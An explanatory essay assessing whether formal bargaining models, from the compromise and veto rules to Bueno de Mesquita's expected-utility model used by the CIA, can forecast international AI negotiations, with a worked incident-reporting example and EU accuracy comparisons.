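# Can formal bargaining models forecast the outcomes of international AI negotiations?

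## How a bargaining model turns positions into a forecast

A formal bargaining model forecasts how a negotiation will end. An analyst estimates what each party wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has, and a formula or computer program combines these estimates into a predicted outcome. Political scientists have built such models since the 1980s and have applied them to foreign policy crises, European Union laws and climate treaties. Governments now hold the same kind of negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI), including talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, AI legislation in the European Union, a convention in the Council of Europe, summit declarations and technical standards.

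Building a bargaining model takes weeks, so it is worth doing only if the model forecasts better than quicker methods. The quickest is to average what the parties say they want. Another is to ask well-informed people what they expect.

### What a forecast can be about

Someone who asks how a negotiation will end may want to know whether there will be an agreement, what it will say, or who will join it. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. *Predicting Paris*, a comparison of forecasting methods for the Paris climate conference of December 2015, notes that it was far from certain beforehand that governments would agree on anything, since they had failed to in Copenhagen six years earlier. The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had a settled text and took effect without the United States. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious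 Program*, use this example to show that even a superpower may be unable to block a treaty.

Most of the models and tests concern the content of an agreement. In *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) drew conclusions from the largest comparison of bargaining models then attempted, which they note covered only European Union proposals that had reached a final decision. It left out proposals that the European Commission withdrew or that governments left undecided. A good score on such a test is evidence that a model can forecast the terms of a deal once there is one. It provides almost no information about the chance of a deal, which may be what people most want to know about a first treaty on AI.

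### The inputs

In an invented example, four governments are negotiating over a duty for AI developers to report serious incidents, and they disagree about how binding it should be. An analyst marks the possible outcomes on an *issue scale*, a line from 0 to 100. At 0 there is no duty. At 40 the governments make a non-binding promise to encourage reporting. At 70 the duty is law but carries no penalty, and at 100 it is law with inspections and fines. Any other dispute in the talks, such as how quickly a developer must report, needs its own scale.

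Few people would dispute the order of those options, but the distances between them are a matter of judgement, such as whether the voluntary promise should sit at 40 or at 20. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data, where they asked experts to put exact scores on options that had a clear order but no obvious spacing. Team members disagreed about how much harm this did.

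A party's *position* is the point on the scale that it supports. This may be its opening demand or the outcome it privately wants, which can be quite different. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains that his first forecasting model used only the position a party stated or that analysts could infer from its conduct, while his second can use either that position or the outcome the party privately wants. He concedes that true preferences are hard to know in practice.

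*Salience* is how much a party cares about the issue compared with other matters, usually scored from 0 to 100. *Capability* is the party's potential influence, which other writers call power or clout. Bueno de Mesquita defines it as a party's potential to persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. The models multiply capability by salience because salience represents how hard the party will actually try. A government with a capability of 100 and a salience of 30 therefore has a weight of 3,000, less than the 5,400 of a middling power with a capability of 60 and a salience of 90.

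The last input is the *status quo*, meaning what holds if the talks produce nothing. Hovi and Sprinz point out that either an existing joint arrangement carries on or each country goes back to deciding for itself. The existing arrangement continues if governments fail to amend an old treaty, while each country usually decides for itself if they fail to agree on a first one.

### Where the numbers come from

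Researchers can look for these numbers in votes, documents or interviews. *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2025) reviews all three for the Council, where the member states' ministers decide on EU laws. Votes are a poor guide because ministers treat open disagreement as bad manners and seldom vote against a proposal. Official documents contain more about procedure than about who wanted what. So researchers interview people who followed the talks. The third version of the largest such collection, Decision-Making in the European Union (DEU), drew on 494 interviews about 141 proposals. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) has since extended the method to the European Parliament, with 119 experts and 113 disputed issues, and checked the interviews against documents and amendments.

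Interviews are slow and expensive, and nobody can attach a margin of error to the estimates they produce. Capability is the hardest input to estimate. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reproduces scores from a researcher who asked fifteen informants to rate each member state's power from 0 to 100. Their answers ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria. They nearly agreed only on the United Kingdom, which they scored between 80 and 100. Golub suspects that the informants had different policy areas in mind, since nobody had told them which to consider. To get a usable score, an analyst should therefore ask about influence on one issue in one forum.

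If a treaty fixes voting weights, a researcher can calculate capability from them instead. The usual method, the Shapley-Shubik index, scores a party by how often its votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Under unanimity every member gets the same score, because any of them can block a proposal. Bueno de Mesquita objects that the index treats all coalitions as equally likely, regardless of what their members want.

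Language models may reduce the work of estimating positions and salience. Benoit and Laver report in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* that the positions language models estimated from party manifestos correlated at around 0.90 with experts' average ratings on five issues. Their salience estimates matched the experts' less closely. Politicians usually state their positions but seldom say what they would give up first, and an issue's salience is meaningful only relative to that of other issues. Diplomatic statements probably also reveal positions more clearly than salience, though evidence from manifestos can't confirm that.

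Such differences matter for forecasting only to the extent that they change the result. In *Expert- And LLM-Generated Data Inputs for the Prediction of Public Policies*, Sprinz and Zolotov ran Bueno de Mesquita's second model on two sets of numbers about the future of German payments for forest protection, one from human experts and one from language models. The forecasts were nearly the same on two issues and 10 points apart on the third. This is a useful check on whether the two sources agree, but it cannot show which was more accurate, because formal negotiations had not begun when Sprinz and Zolotov collected the data.

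### Three formulas and one negotiation

Here are the four governments, with the scores an analyst might give them.

| Party | Position | Capability | Salience | Weight (capability × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 160,000 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 90 | 5,400 | 378,000 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | | | | 18,400 | 838,000 |

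The *median voter prediction* is the position that splits the parties into two equal halves. In the weighted version, the analyst starts at 0 and adds the parties' weights until the sum reaches 9,200, half the total. Party A contributes 6,000 and Party B raises the sum to 10,000, so the forecast is Party B's position, 40.

The idea that political options lie on a line, with the winner somewhere near the middle, owes much to Duncan Black. He showed in 1948 that if every voter has one favourite point and likes other options less the farther they lie from it on either side, the median voter's favourite beats any alternative in a majority vote. If the alternative lies to the right of the median, the median voter and everyone to the left vote against it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to alternatives on the left. According to Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, Black believed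 that the theorem could be developed into a general theory of politics. But as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, the result does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension, so anyone who wants to use it on a treaty has to split the treaty into single issues first.

Another problem is that diplomats seldom take majority votes. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures showing that unanimity or consensus accounted for 79 per cent of the decision rules that international environmental bodies actually used.

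The *compromise model* puts the outcome at the average position, weighted by capability times salience. With *x* for a party's position, *c* for its capability and *s* for its salience, and Σ for a sum over all the parties:

forecast = Σ (*c* × *s* × *x*) ÷ Σ (*c* × *s*)

In the example, the result is 838,000 ÷ 18,400, or about 46. Golub credits the formal statement of the model to Van den Bos in 1991. The model has a justification in bargaining theory and also fits common sense. Every party pulls the result towards its own position, including parties that a majority could outvote. The analyst then has to translate the number back into treaty terms, in this case something slightly firmer than a voluntary promise.

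An analyst who mistakes bluffs for preferences will get a distorted average because, as Golub notes, the compromise model does not penalize extreme positions. Suppose Party C wants 70 but opens at 100, and the analyst writes down 100. The compromise forecast rises from about 46 to about 54. The weighted median does not have this weakness and stays at 40.

The *veto rule* starts from the status quo. A proposal passes only if no party whose consent is necessary finds it worse than having no deal. If *q* is the status quo and *y* the proposed outcome, then for every such party

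|*y* − *x*| ≤ |*q* − *x*|

or in words, the outcome may lie no farther from the party's position than the status quo does. In the example the status quo is 0 and so is Party A's position. Anything above 0 is worse for A than no deal. If A's consent is necessary, the forecast is 0.

This rule draws on two traditions in political science. Arild Underdal argued that where an agreement needs everyone's consent, the least enthusiastic party sets its limits. George Tsebelis developed a theory of "veto players", who must all agree to any change in the status quo. Hovi and Sprinz compare the two and show that a veto protects whatever is already in place, so it does not always favour weak rules. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could also stop them from being lifted. Similarly, if the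 four governments already had a reporting duty at 40, Party A could not repeal it against B's veto.

The same table therefore yields forecasts of 46, 40 and 0. A diplomat might not care about the difference between the first two, but the third is a forecast of failure. Choosing between it and the other two depends on whether the other parties need Party A, which the table doesn't show.

If they don't, the analyst can remove A and recalculate. Among B, C and D, the compromise model gives about 68 and the weighted median 70. The veto rule now allows anything from 0 to 80, since B would accept any outcome up to 40 points from its own position. Who joins therefore affects what the agreement will say. A smaller group can have a stricter treaty, but the most powerful government would be outside it.

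The veto rule often gives only a range of outcomes, and a range as wide as 0 to 80 is hardly a forecast. Where the outcome falls within the range may depend on whether one party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or on the order in which proposals are considered. Hovi and Sprinz work through a case in which two parties each have a proposal and both prefer either one to the status quo. The proposal considered first loses, because the other party vetoes it, knowing that its own comes next and will pass.

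The rule's forecast is also sensitive to small changes in a party's position. If Party A wanted 10 instead of 0, perhaps because its own companies would like a little more information about incidents, it would accept anything up to 20, and a weak agreement would become possible. The compromise forecast would rise only from 46 to 49. Side payments, which Underdal allowed for, can have a similar effect, because a reluctant government may give way on one issue if it gets something on another. None of the three formulas can represent that trade, because each covers only one issue at a time.

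Errors in the scores also change the forecast, and the effect depends on the formula. If the analyst has overrated Party A's salience and lowers it from 60 to 30, the compromise forecast rises gradually from 46 to 54. The weighted median stays at 40 until the salience drops below 44, then jumps to 70. Informants can give very different scores, so it is risky to give a minister a single number. Bueno de Mesquita commonly runs his models many times with slightly different inputs and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results.

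### Scoring a forecast

Once a negotiation is over, an analyst places the actual outcome on the same scale and measures the distance to the forecast. If the four governments settle on the voluntary promise at 40, the weighted median has no error, the compromise model misses by about 6 points and the veto rule by 40. The *mean absolute error* is the average of such misses over many issues:

mean absolute error = Σ |predicted − actual| ÷ number of issues

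One bad miss can dominate the mean absolute error. A model that is off by 5, 10 and 45 points on three issues has a mean absolute error of 20 but a median error of only 10. Bueno de Mesquita therefore reports the median as well. He also noticed that three quarters of the outcomes in a large European data set were multiples of ten. When outcomes are coded that coarsely, a gap of a point or two between models means little.

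Many of the published tests are *back-tests*, in which a researcher runs a model on a negotiation whose outcome is already known. Back-tests are the only way to collect many cases quickly, but an expert who remembers how the talks ended may unintentionally give the winners higher influence scores.

A test of a forecasting model needs a *naive baseline*, a forecast made without any theory, such as the middle of the scale or the plain average of the parties' positions. Always guessing 50 on a 100-point scale would miss by 25 points on average if outcomes fell evenly along the scale, and by less if they clustered in the middle, so a model that misses by 20 points may be adding little. Golub quotes the political scientist Christopher Achen's rule that a fair test of a model is whether it beats "very simple" baselines of this kind. On European Union decisions, the compromise model did no better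 than the unweighted average of positions when capability was taken from formal voting power. Its typical error was 17 to 27 points.

Schneider and colleagues reply that prediction differs from explanation. They argue that a plain average may come close to the outcome without explaining why the parties reached it. That is a fair defence of theory, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast.

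Baselines also show which cases are worth testing. In the invented talks, the middle of the scale is 50, the plain average of positions is 52.5 and the compromise model gives 46. If the governments settle at 48, all three forecasts are close, so the result doesn't show whether measuring capability and salience improved the forecast. If the talks collapse and the outcome stays at 0, all three are far off and only the veto rule is right.

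## The CIA's expected-utility forecasts and the 90 per cent claim

The median, the compromise model and the veto rule all use the parties' starting positions. Diplomats change their positions during talks, often under pressure, and Bueno de Mesquita designed his first forecasting model, the *expected-utility model*, to represent this. It uses each party's position, salience and capability scores to calculate who would challenge whom, who would give way and what position each would then hold. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the model in the 1980s under the name Policon. Much of its reputation comes from the claim that its forecasts were accurate about 90 per cent of the time.

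### How a party decides whether to challenge

The model takes the parties two at a time. Party A decides whether to demand that Party B adopt A's position. If A makes the demand, B either resists or gives in. The model uses B's salience, written as a fraction, as the probability that B resists, so a party that cares little about the issue will probably give in. If B resists, A wins with probability *P*.

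Third parties affect *P*. Each party in the talks backs whichever of the two positions is closer to its own. The force of its backing equals its capability times its salience times the difference between its distances from the two positions. *P* is the share of the total force on A's side.

If A makes no demand, B may stay where it is or move of its own accord. The model assumes that parties who move without pressure move towards the weighted median, because they care about their own security as well as the issue. Such a move could help or hurt A, depending on where A stands.

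Bueno de Mesquita has A compare two expected values. In slightly simplified notation they are:

challenge = *s* × [*P* × U(win) + (1 − *P*) × U(lose)] + (1 − *s*) × U(win)

no challenge = *Q* × U(B stays) + (1 − *Q*) × [*T* × U(better) + (1 − *T*) × U(worse)]

Here *s* is B's salience and *U* is the value A puts on a result. *Q* is the probability that B stays put, which he sets at 0.5 when he has no independent estimate. *T* is the probability that a voluntary move by B would help A. A's expected gain from a challenge is the first value minus the second, and A challenges if the gain is above zero.

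For each pair, the program makes four such calculations:

1. A's estimate of what A would gain by challenging B.
2. A's estimate of what B would gain by challenging A.
3. B's estimate of what A would gain by challenging B.
4. B's estimate of what B would gain by challenging A.

A and B can disagree about the same quantity because their attitudes to risk may differ. The program estimates these attitudes from how exposed each party is, so the analyst doesn't enter them. This assumes that a party whose rivals would gain a lot by challenging it must have been willing to take risks.

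Two parties then clash if both expect to gain from a challenge, and nothing happens if neither does. If only one expects to gain, the other concedes, and it concedes more the larger its expected loss is relative to the first party's expected gain. A party facing several demands accepts the one its rival can best enforce or, if they are equally enforceable, the one that requires the smallest change in its position. The program then finds the new weighted median and starts another round.

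### One pair in numbers

In the invented talks on incident reporting, Party A wanted no duty (position 0, capability 100, salience 60) and Party C wanted a legal duty without penalties (position 70, capability 60, salience 90). Modelling this pair requires formulas for U and for risk, which Bueno de Mesquita's papers give in conflicting forms. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) reconstructed a working version in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. The calculation below uses their formulas and their setting of *Q* = 1, which means that each party expects the other to keep its position unless challenged.

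A's force is 6,000 × 70 = 420,000, and C's is 378,000. Party D is 70 points closer to C's position than to A's and adds 210,000 to C's side. Party B is only 10 points closer to C's position and adds 40,000. So A's chance of winning is 420,000 ÷ 1,048,000, or about 0.40, even though A is the most powerful government in the talks.

With *d* for the distance between the two parties as a share of the whole range, here 0.7, and *r* for attitude to risk, the values are:

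U(win) = 2 − 4 × (0.5 − 0.5*d*)ʳ

U(lose) = 2 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.5*d*)ʳ

U(other party stays) = 2 − 4 × 0.5ʳ

The program first ignores risk by setting *r* to 1. Winning is then worth 1.4, losing −1.4 and leaving things alone 0. The expected gains are:

A challenges C: 0.9 × (0.40 × 1.4 − 0.60 × 1.4) + 0.1 × 1.4 ≈ −0.11

C challenges A: 0.6 × (0.60 × 1.4 − 0.40 × 1.4) + 0.4 × 1.4 ≈ 0.73

C would challenge and A would not. A's concession is the distance between them multiplied by the ratio of the two numbers, 70 × 0.11 ÷ 0.73, so A moves from 0 to about 11.

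After this first pass, the program adds up what the other parties would gain by challenging each government and converts the totals into values of *r*, from 0.5 for the most exposed party to 2 for the safest. A is the most exposed of these four governments and C is the safest, so A becomes risk-seeking and C becomes cautious. The program then repeats the whole calculation with the new values.

| Estimate | A's gain from challenging C | C's gain from challenging A |
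|---|---|---|
| Both parties, before risk | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Party A (*r* = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Party C (*r* = 2) | −0.60 | 0.24 |

A now expects a small gain from a challenge that previously looked like a mistake. A and C both expect to gain, so they clash. C has the larger expected gain and wins, and A must move all the way to 70 unless another government offers it easier terms. The risk adjustment has increased A's concession from 11 points to as much as 70, although no informant provided any information about risk. The formula that Scholz and colleagues use also assigns the values 0.5 and 2 to some party in every negotiation, however similar the parties are.

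The equations have no term for the status quo that would hold if the talks failed. The closest term is the chance that a rival keeps its current position. Party A prefers no agreement to a duty at 11, and it can block that duty if the talks require its consent. An analyst applying this model to a treaty negotiated by consensus would have to account for the veto separately.

### Attempts to rebuild the model

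Bueno de Mesquita did not publish his program, because his former firm owned the code, but he maintained that his papers contained enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to it. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, tested this claim. They found notation that changed from paper to paper, formulas that contradicted one another and steps that no paper defined. Even *Q* was 1 in a 1985 paper and 0.5 in a 1986 paper.

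Their main test case came from a 1994 chapter by Bueno de Mesquita. Ten European governments disagreed about how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted 4 years, Belgium, Greece and Ireland wanted 7, and France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted 10. The chapter contains charts, each comparing one country's expected gains with those of the others. The reconstruction put every country labelled on two of these charts in the right quadrant. The third chart, supposedly showing the Dutch point of view, matched the reconstruction of Luxembourg's instead, and Scholz and colleagues concluded that the published chart was a mistake.

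They calculated that the odds of placing nine countries correctly by chance were about four in a million. That somewhat overstates the evidence. Countries with the same position have the same chance of winning against any given opponent, so they tend to end up in the same quadrant and are not separate successes. Still, the match is good enough to suggest the reconstruction is close to the original.

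The reconstruction is less close on the forecast itself. The 1994 chapter predicted a delay of 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. The reconstruction gave 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6 after the sixth, seventh and eighth. Scholz and colleagues saw no reason in the algorithm to expect the numbers to settle. An analyst who stopped after the sixth round would have missed by more than a year, even though the seventh-round forecast was almost exactly right.

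On the same inputs, the compromise model gives about 7.4 years and the weighted median gives 7. Both are further from the outcome than either of Bueno de Mesquita's published forecasts, so the simulated bargaining seems to have improved the forecast in this case. But this is one example, and the chapter reported the prediction and the outcome together.

When Scholz and colleagues changed *Q* from 1 to 0.5, Greece and Belgium moved to different quadrants on one chart. They also tried a second published case, from 1997, and with either value their results were very different from the original ones. They had wanted to build the model into software agents, but concluded that this would be premature. Someone who programs the published equations today to forecast AI talks therefore can't assume that the CIA's version would have given the same answers, or that Policon's record applies to their own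 program.

### What the CIA's evaluation measured

Policon was originally the name of a company, later Decision Insights, that Bueno de Mesquita founded in 1981 with Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski. At the CIA, specialists on a country or issue supplied the scores, and the program used them to produce the forecast.

The main account of how well this worked comes from Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. He wrote about Policon in the agency's classified journal, in an article republished in a public collection in 1995, and wrote about it again in 2002. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) quotes him at length in *Judging Judgment*. Feder liked that the method made it easy for analysts to avoid assuming that the future would resemble the past. They could change an input to see which developments would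 alter the forecast, and then watch for them. They also used the model to judge whether a government was in danger. If the predicted outcome was far from what a prime minister wanted, he or she might be about to fall, and Feder recalled that analysts had foreseen several collapses this way.

In a profile published by the Hoover Institution, Feder said the CIA had tested the model on "scores of issues" in real time and found it accurate 90 per cent of the time. The real-time testing matters because it rules out the main weakness of back-tests.

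Feder's 1995 article also gave results for the analysts who had supplied the inputs. As Bueno de Mesquita reports them, the figures are:

| | On target | Exact hit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Analysts who supplied the inputs | about 90% | about 30% |

Feder compared forecasts to shots at a target, where a bull's-eye was an exact hit and a forecast that was merely on target landed somewhere near the right outcome. Bueno de Mesquita also describes the 90 per cent as pointing "in the right direction", which could be a much easier standard to meet. Suppose that governments start with no reporting duty, at 0, and settle on the voluntary promise at 40. A forecast of 70 is in the right direction, because it predicted that governments would do something, but it is not an exact hit. Whether it is near the right outcome depends on how generous the evaluator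 is. For most purposes, forecasting a binding law when governments agreed only to encourage reporting would be a serious mistake.

If both columns are right, about 30 per cent of the model's forecasts and 60 per cent of the analysts' were near misses. The benefit of the model's extra precision depends on the size of those misses. If they were typically 5 points for both, the extra exact hits would lower the mean absolute error by only 1.5 points. If they were typically 30 points, the improvement would be 9 points.

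The questions were of different kinds. Bueno de Mesquita lists eighteen, taken from Feder and a later academic review. They include how fully France would take part in the US missile defence programme, who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed and what the price of oil would be. A forecast about the coup could only be right or wrong, and random guessing would be right half the time, whereas a forecast of the oil price could be close without being exact. A single accuracy rate for such a mix is hard to interpret even with a clear scoring rule.

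The number of cases is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita refers to more than 1,700, many times more than "scores of issues" suggests. The larger number may include every use of the model, whether or not anyone later checked the result.

### Was the model better than the analysts?

People tend to leave out these details when they repeat the figure. In Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*, the host introduced a 2009 talk by mentioning a 90 per cent accuracy rate in predicting political trends and listing successful predictions, including those of the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Good Friday Agreement.

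Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who also tested role-playing as a way to predict conflicts, criticised the claim in 2002. He pointed out that, according to Feder's own article, the analysts were also right 90 per cent of the time. If so, the CIA could have got equally accurate forecasts by asking its analysts, without running a model.

Bueno de Mesquita replied in 2011 that Green had not mentioned that the model predicted the exact outcome twice as often as the analysts did. Feder had also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right, although its only information came from those same analysts.

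This is a good answer to Green, who should have reported the exact hits, but it changes what the claim is about. If the model won every disagreement and the two still had roughly equal on-target rates, they can hardly ever have disagreed about roughly where an outcome would fall, so the model's advantage must have been almost entirely in precision. That could be very useful to a government that wants to know whether a reporting duty will be voluntary or binding. But most people would probably take a 90 per cent success rate to mean that the model foresaw events the experts missed.

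The evidence for greater precision depends on how Feder defined an exact hit. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that the meaning of the 90 per cent figure "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. The same problem affects the 60 per cent figure. An exact hit may also be easier to achieve with a program that produces a number on a scale than with an analyst's written paragraph, depending on how the evaluator translates the paragraph.

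Philip Tetlock, who had tested experts' political forecasts and found them poor, raised two further objections, which Bueno de Mesquita quotes and answers in *Judging Judgment*. One was that a high success rate means little if the questions are easy, like whether it will rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied with his eighteen questions, few of which look easy, but they are only a sample, and readers can't tell how many simpler questions were in the full set. The CIA has declassified that analysts asked these questions but not when they asked them, which matters because a forecast of Khomeini's successor is far more impressive five years ahead than five days ahead.

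Tetlock also objected that individual experts are easy to beat, and that the model might be no more accurate than an average of their views. This is harder to answer from the CIA's record because Feder, as Bueno de Mesquita reports it, compared the model only with the analysts' own forecasts. Without a comparison to a weighted average of the scores the analysts had supplied, we can't tell whether the rounds of simulated bargaining improved the forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita responded mainly with tests of his second model. In one, he used data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would become. The model's mean error was larger than that of a no-change forecast in the 1980s, but smaller after 1990. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is a back-test, and the model is not the one the CIA used.

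### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Some of the record is public. Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, defended the expected-utility model against critics who thought political science had discredited itself by failing to predict the end of the Cold War. They argued that accurate predictions are valuable evidence for a theory, partly because nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit what happened. They thought the model, the knowledge of area specialists and research on peace between democracies were together beginning to provide a basis for accurate prediction.

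They cite about a dozen books, papers and articles that applied the model. One, on whether both Koreas would join the United Nations, appeared after the vote, but the editor noted that the journal had accepted it before the vote. An even better example is Bueno de Mesquita's 1984 forecast, quoted by Scholz and colleagues, that Khamenei and Rafsanjani would be able to dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei succeeded Khomeini as Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani became president.

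Other evidence is harder to examine. For the Soviet coup, Ray and Russett cite Decision Insights' own assessment, dated 19 August 1991, and attribute another statement to a telephone conversation with the firm's chairman. The firm had served more than thirty-seven private clients in the previous eighteen months, and companies that pay for forecasts have little reason to publish them. The CIA's own files may contain the best evidence. McKelvey filed a freedom-of-information request, *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, asking the agency for the Policon software, its manuals and any studies from 1978 to 1990. The request's public page still lists it as awaiting a response, with an estimated completion date of October 2023.

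Bueno de Mesquita counts hundreds of forecasts that journals and books published or accepted before anyone knew the outcome, and he invites readers to check them. A complete count would be fair evidence, since an editor who accepts a forecast before the event can't know whether it will be right. But there is no full public list that includes the misses, and people retell successes, such as the one about Iran, because they came true.

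The record justifies taking the method seriously. A well-placed insider found, from forecasts made in advance, that a program could be more precise than the specialists who supplied its numbers. A foreign ministry preparing for AI talks might get a similar benefit by having its own specialists score the parties, but it would have no good reason to attach a 90 per cent probability to the result. It should also calculate the weighted average from the same scores. Researchers were able to compare that average with more complicated models on European Union decisions, and Christopher Achen found that it did at least as well.

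## Which model came closest on 162 European Union decisions

Achen's finding comes from *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book he edited with Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and Thomas König. Its contributors ran their competing models on the same 66 proposals for European Union laws, which contained 162 disputed issues. Schneider and colleagues write in the concluding chapter that, until then, anyone whose favourite model did badly could blame the choice of cases. Achen compares the models' accuracy in his chapter, *Evaluating political decision-making models*.

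### What went into the comparison

Most of the proposals were everyday EU business, such as the wording of health warnings on tobacco or the funding of student exchanges. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) reports that the researchers included a proposal only if the Council discussed it in 1999 or 2000, the news service Agence Europe mentioned it, and an expert confirmed that it was at least mildly controversial.

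The researchers then interviewed more than 150 people who had followed the talks. The interviews averaged 100 minutes, and the researchers tried to hold them before the final decision, so hindsight is less of a problem than in most back-tests.

Each issue had a scale from 0 to 100, with the two most extreme parties at the ends. On 109 issues the options could be ranked but had no natural spacing, and 20 issues concerned quantities such as sums of money. The other 33 issues had only two options. If the outcome on one of these is 100, a forecast of 60 is off by 40 points even though it is closer to the correct option.

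### Rules or bargaining

Procedural models start from the legal rules about who may propose, who may amend and how many votes a proposal needs. Suppose seven governments stand at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the existing law is at 0 and the Commission wants 80. If the Commission makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal that needs unanimity, it has to satisfy the government at 10, which will accept nothing above 20. If five votes out of seven are enough, the Commission can ignore the governments at 10 and 20. The decisive government is then the one at 30, which will accept anything up to 60, so the forecast triples from 20 to 60.

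Bargaining models, which include the compromise model and the expected-utility model, assume that the parties settle the matter in informal talks before anyone votes. The rules still affect who takes part, how much weight each party has and what happens if the talks fail. If the seven governments and the Commission all have equal weight, the compromise model predicts 45 under either voting rule.

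Mixed models put a round of bargaining before the vote. In one, parties first trade influence on issues they care little about for influence on issues they care more about. Another reduces all the disputes in a proposal to a single line of conflict and then applies the voting rule. Both had high average errors. The best mixed model identifies the majority coalition with the least internal conflict and averages its members' positions, but it still did worse than averaging all parties' positions.

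The compromise model made the best predictions and the purely procedural models made the worst. Schneider and colleagues found that the more procedural detail a mixed model contained, the worse it did. The expected-utility model was only slightly better than the procedural ones. The exchange model, in which pairs of parties trade concessions across issues, did not beat the compromise model. The trades it predicted would have done bystanders about twice as much harm as good, and governments that lose from other parties' deals have a reason to obstruct them.

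The expected-utility model had done as well as the other two, or slightly better, in an earlier trial on a small set of Council decisions. Bueno de Mesquita and Stokman published that trial in 1994, in the same volume as the forecast about car emission standards in the previous section. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, and Schneider and colleagues now think the expected-utility model was lucky. That is a good reason not to put much trust in a model's success on a dozen or so issues.

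Schneider and colleagues argue that the rules mattered so little because EU officials prefer unanimity even when the law lets a majority win. The same governments meet repeatedly, and their alliances shift. A single line of conflict accounts for only a third of the variation in their positions, so a minister may need help next month from a government he or she outvotes this month. Dutch diplomats reported that when Cyprus tried to hold up a settlement on membership talks with Turkey in December 2004, Jacques Chirac ended its resistance by saying, "This is not the way we do business in the EU".

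Bueno de Mesquita accepts much of this. He designed his models for negotiations in which parties can threaten and coerce each other, and he expects them to do less well where the same parties deal with each other indefinitely and can trade favours. This defence is reasonable because the limitation follows from how the model works, but it means the EU results don't support using the expected-utility model elsewhere.

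### How large the errors were

Bueno de Mesquita calculated the errors on all 162 issues. In the figures below, every party's capability is set equal, so the average is weighted by salience alone.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (compromise model) | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Median voter prediction | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Expected-utility model | 30.2 | 20.5 |

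Some very large misses pulled up the mean errors.

None of these errors is small. Always guessing 50 would miss by 50 points on any issue that ended at either extreme of the scale. If all 33 two-option issues ended that way and outcomes on the other 129 were spread evenly along the scale, the guess would miss by about 30 points on average. By this rough benchmark, the expected-utility model, with its simulated challenges and concessions, was no more accurate than always guessing 50, while the weighted average was about a quarter more accurate.

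Estimates of capability did not help either. When Bueno de Mesquita used formal voting power on issues that a majority could decide, the mean error of the weighted average rose from 22.5 to 23.7.

Schneider, Finke and Bailer found the same problem with a different set of models, all versions of the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It predicts the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is how much better off it is with the deal than without one.

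| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Exact hits | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash with salience | 19.5 | 31 | 73 |
| Plain Nash | 21.0 | 33 | 70 |
| Nash with domestic constraints | 22.9 | 29 | 63 |
| Nash with voting power | 25.5 | 58 | 74 |
| Median | 27.2 | 54 | 63 |

The best of these beats the weighted average by 3 points, but the two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable because Schneider, Finke and Bailer placed any party's missing position halfway between the status quo and the Commission's position. That choice alone changed the median's error from 28.0 to 27.2.

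The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The version with voting power has almost twice as many exact hits as the version with salience, so Feder, who reported exact hits for the CIA, would have declared it the winner. But its misses are much larger, which gives it one of the worst average errors. Exact hits are also easier for some methods than for others, because the median always lands on a position that some party holds, whereas an average usually lands between two.

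Accounting for salience, or how much a party cares about an issue, seems to improve the forecasts, but it isn't clear why. In the compromise model, a party that cares more gets more of what it wants. Schneider, Finke and Bailer assume the opposite, that a party that cares more is in a hurry to settle and has to concede more, and they believe their results support this view. Yet the forecasts with and without salience have a correlation of 0.93. Estimating salience could take an analyst weeks and add a point or two of accuracy, without showing whether caring about an issue makes a government stronger or weaker.

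The version with domestic constraints tested Thomas Schelling's idea that a negotiator constrained at home can get more abroad. A minister who can truthfully say that parliament will reject a deal has a credible reason not to give way. Schneider, Finke and Bailer gave extra weight to governments whose parliaments had powerful EU committees with different views from the cabinet's, but this made the forecasts worse. They had expected such constraints to have less effect with fifteen governments than with two, and on many issues the constraints cancelled out.

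Some subjects were harder to forecast than others. The plain Nash solution missed by 22 points on agriculture and by 26 on rules for the internal market, the category of law to which the EU's AI Act belongs. (For the version with salience, the article prints an internal market error of 34.24, which is inconsistent with its own totals. They imply about 23.)

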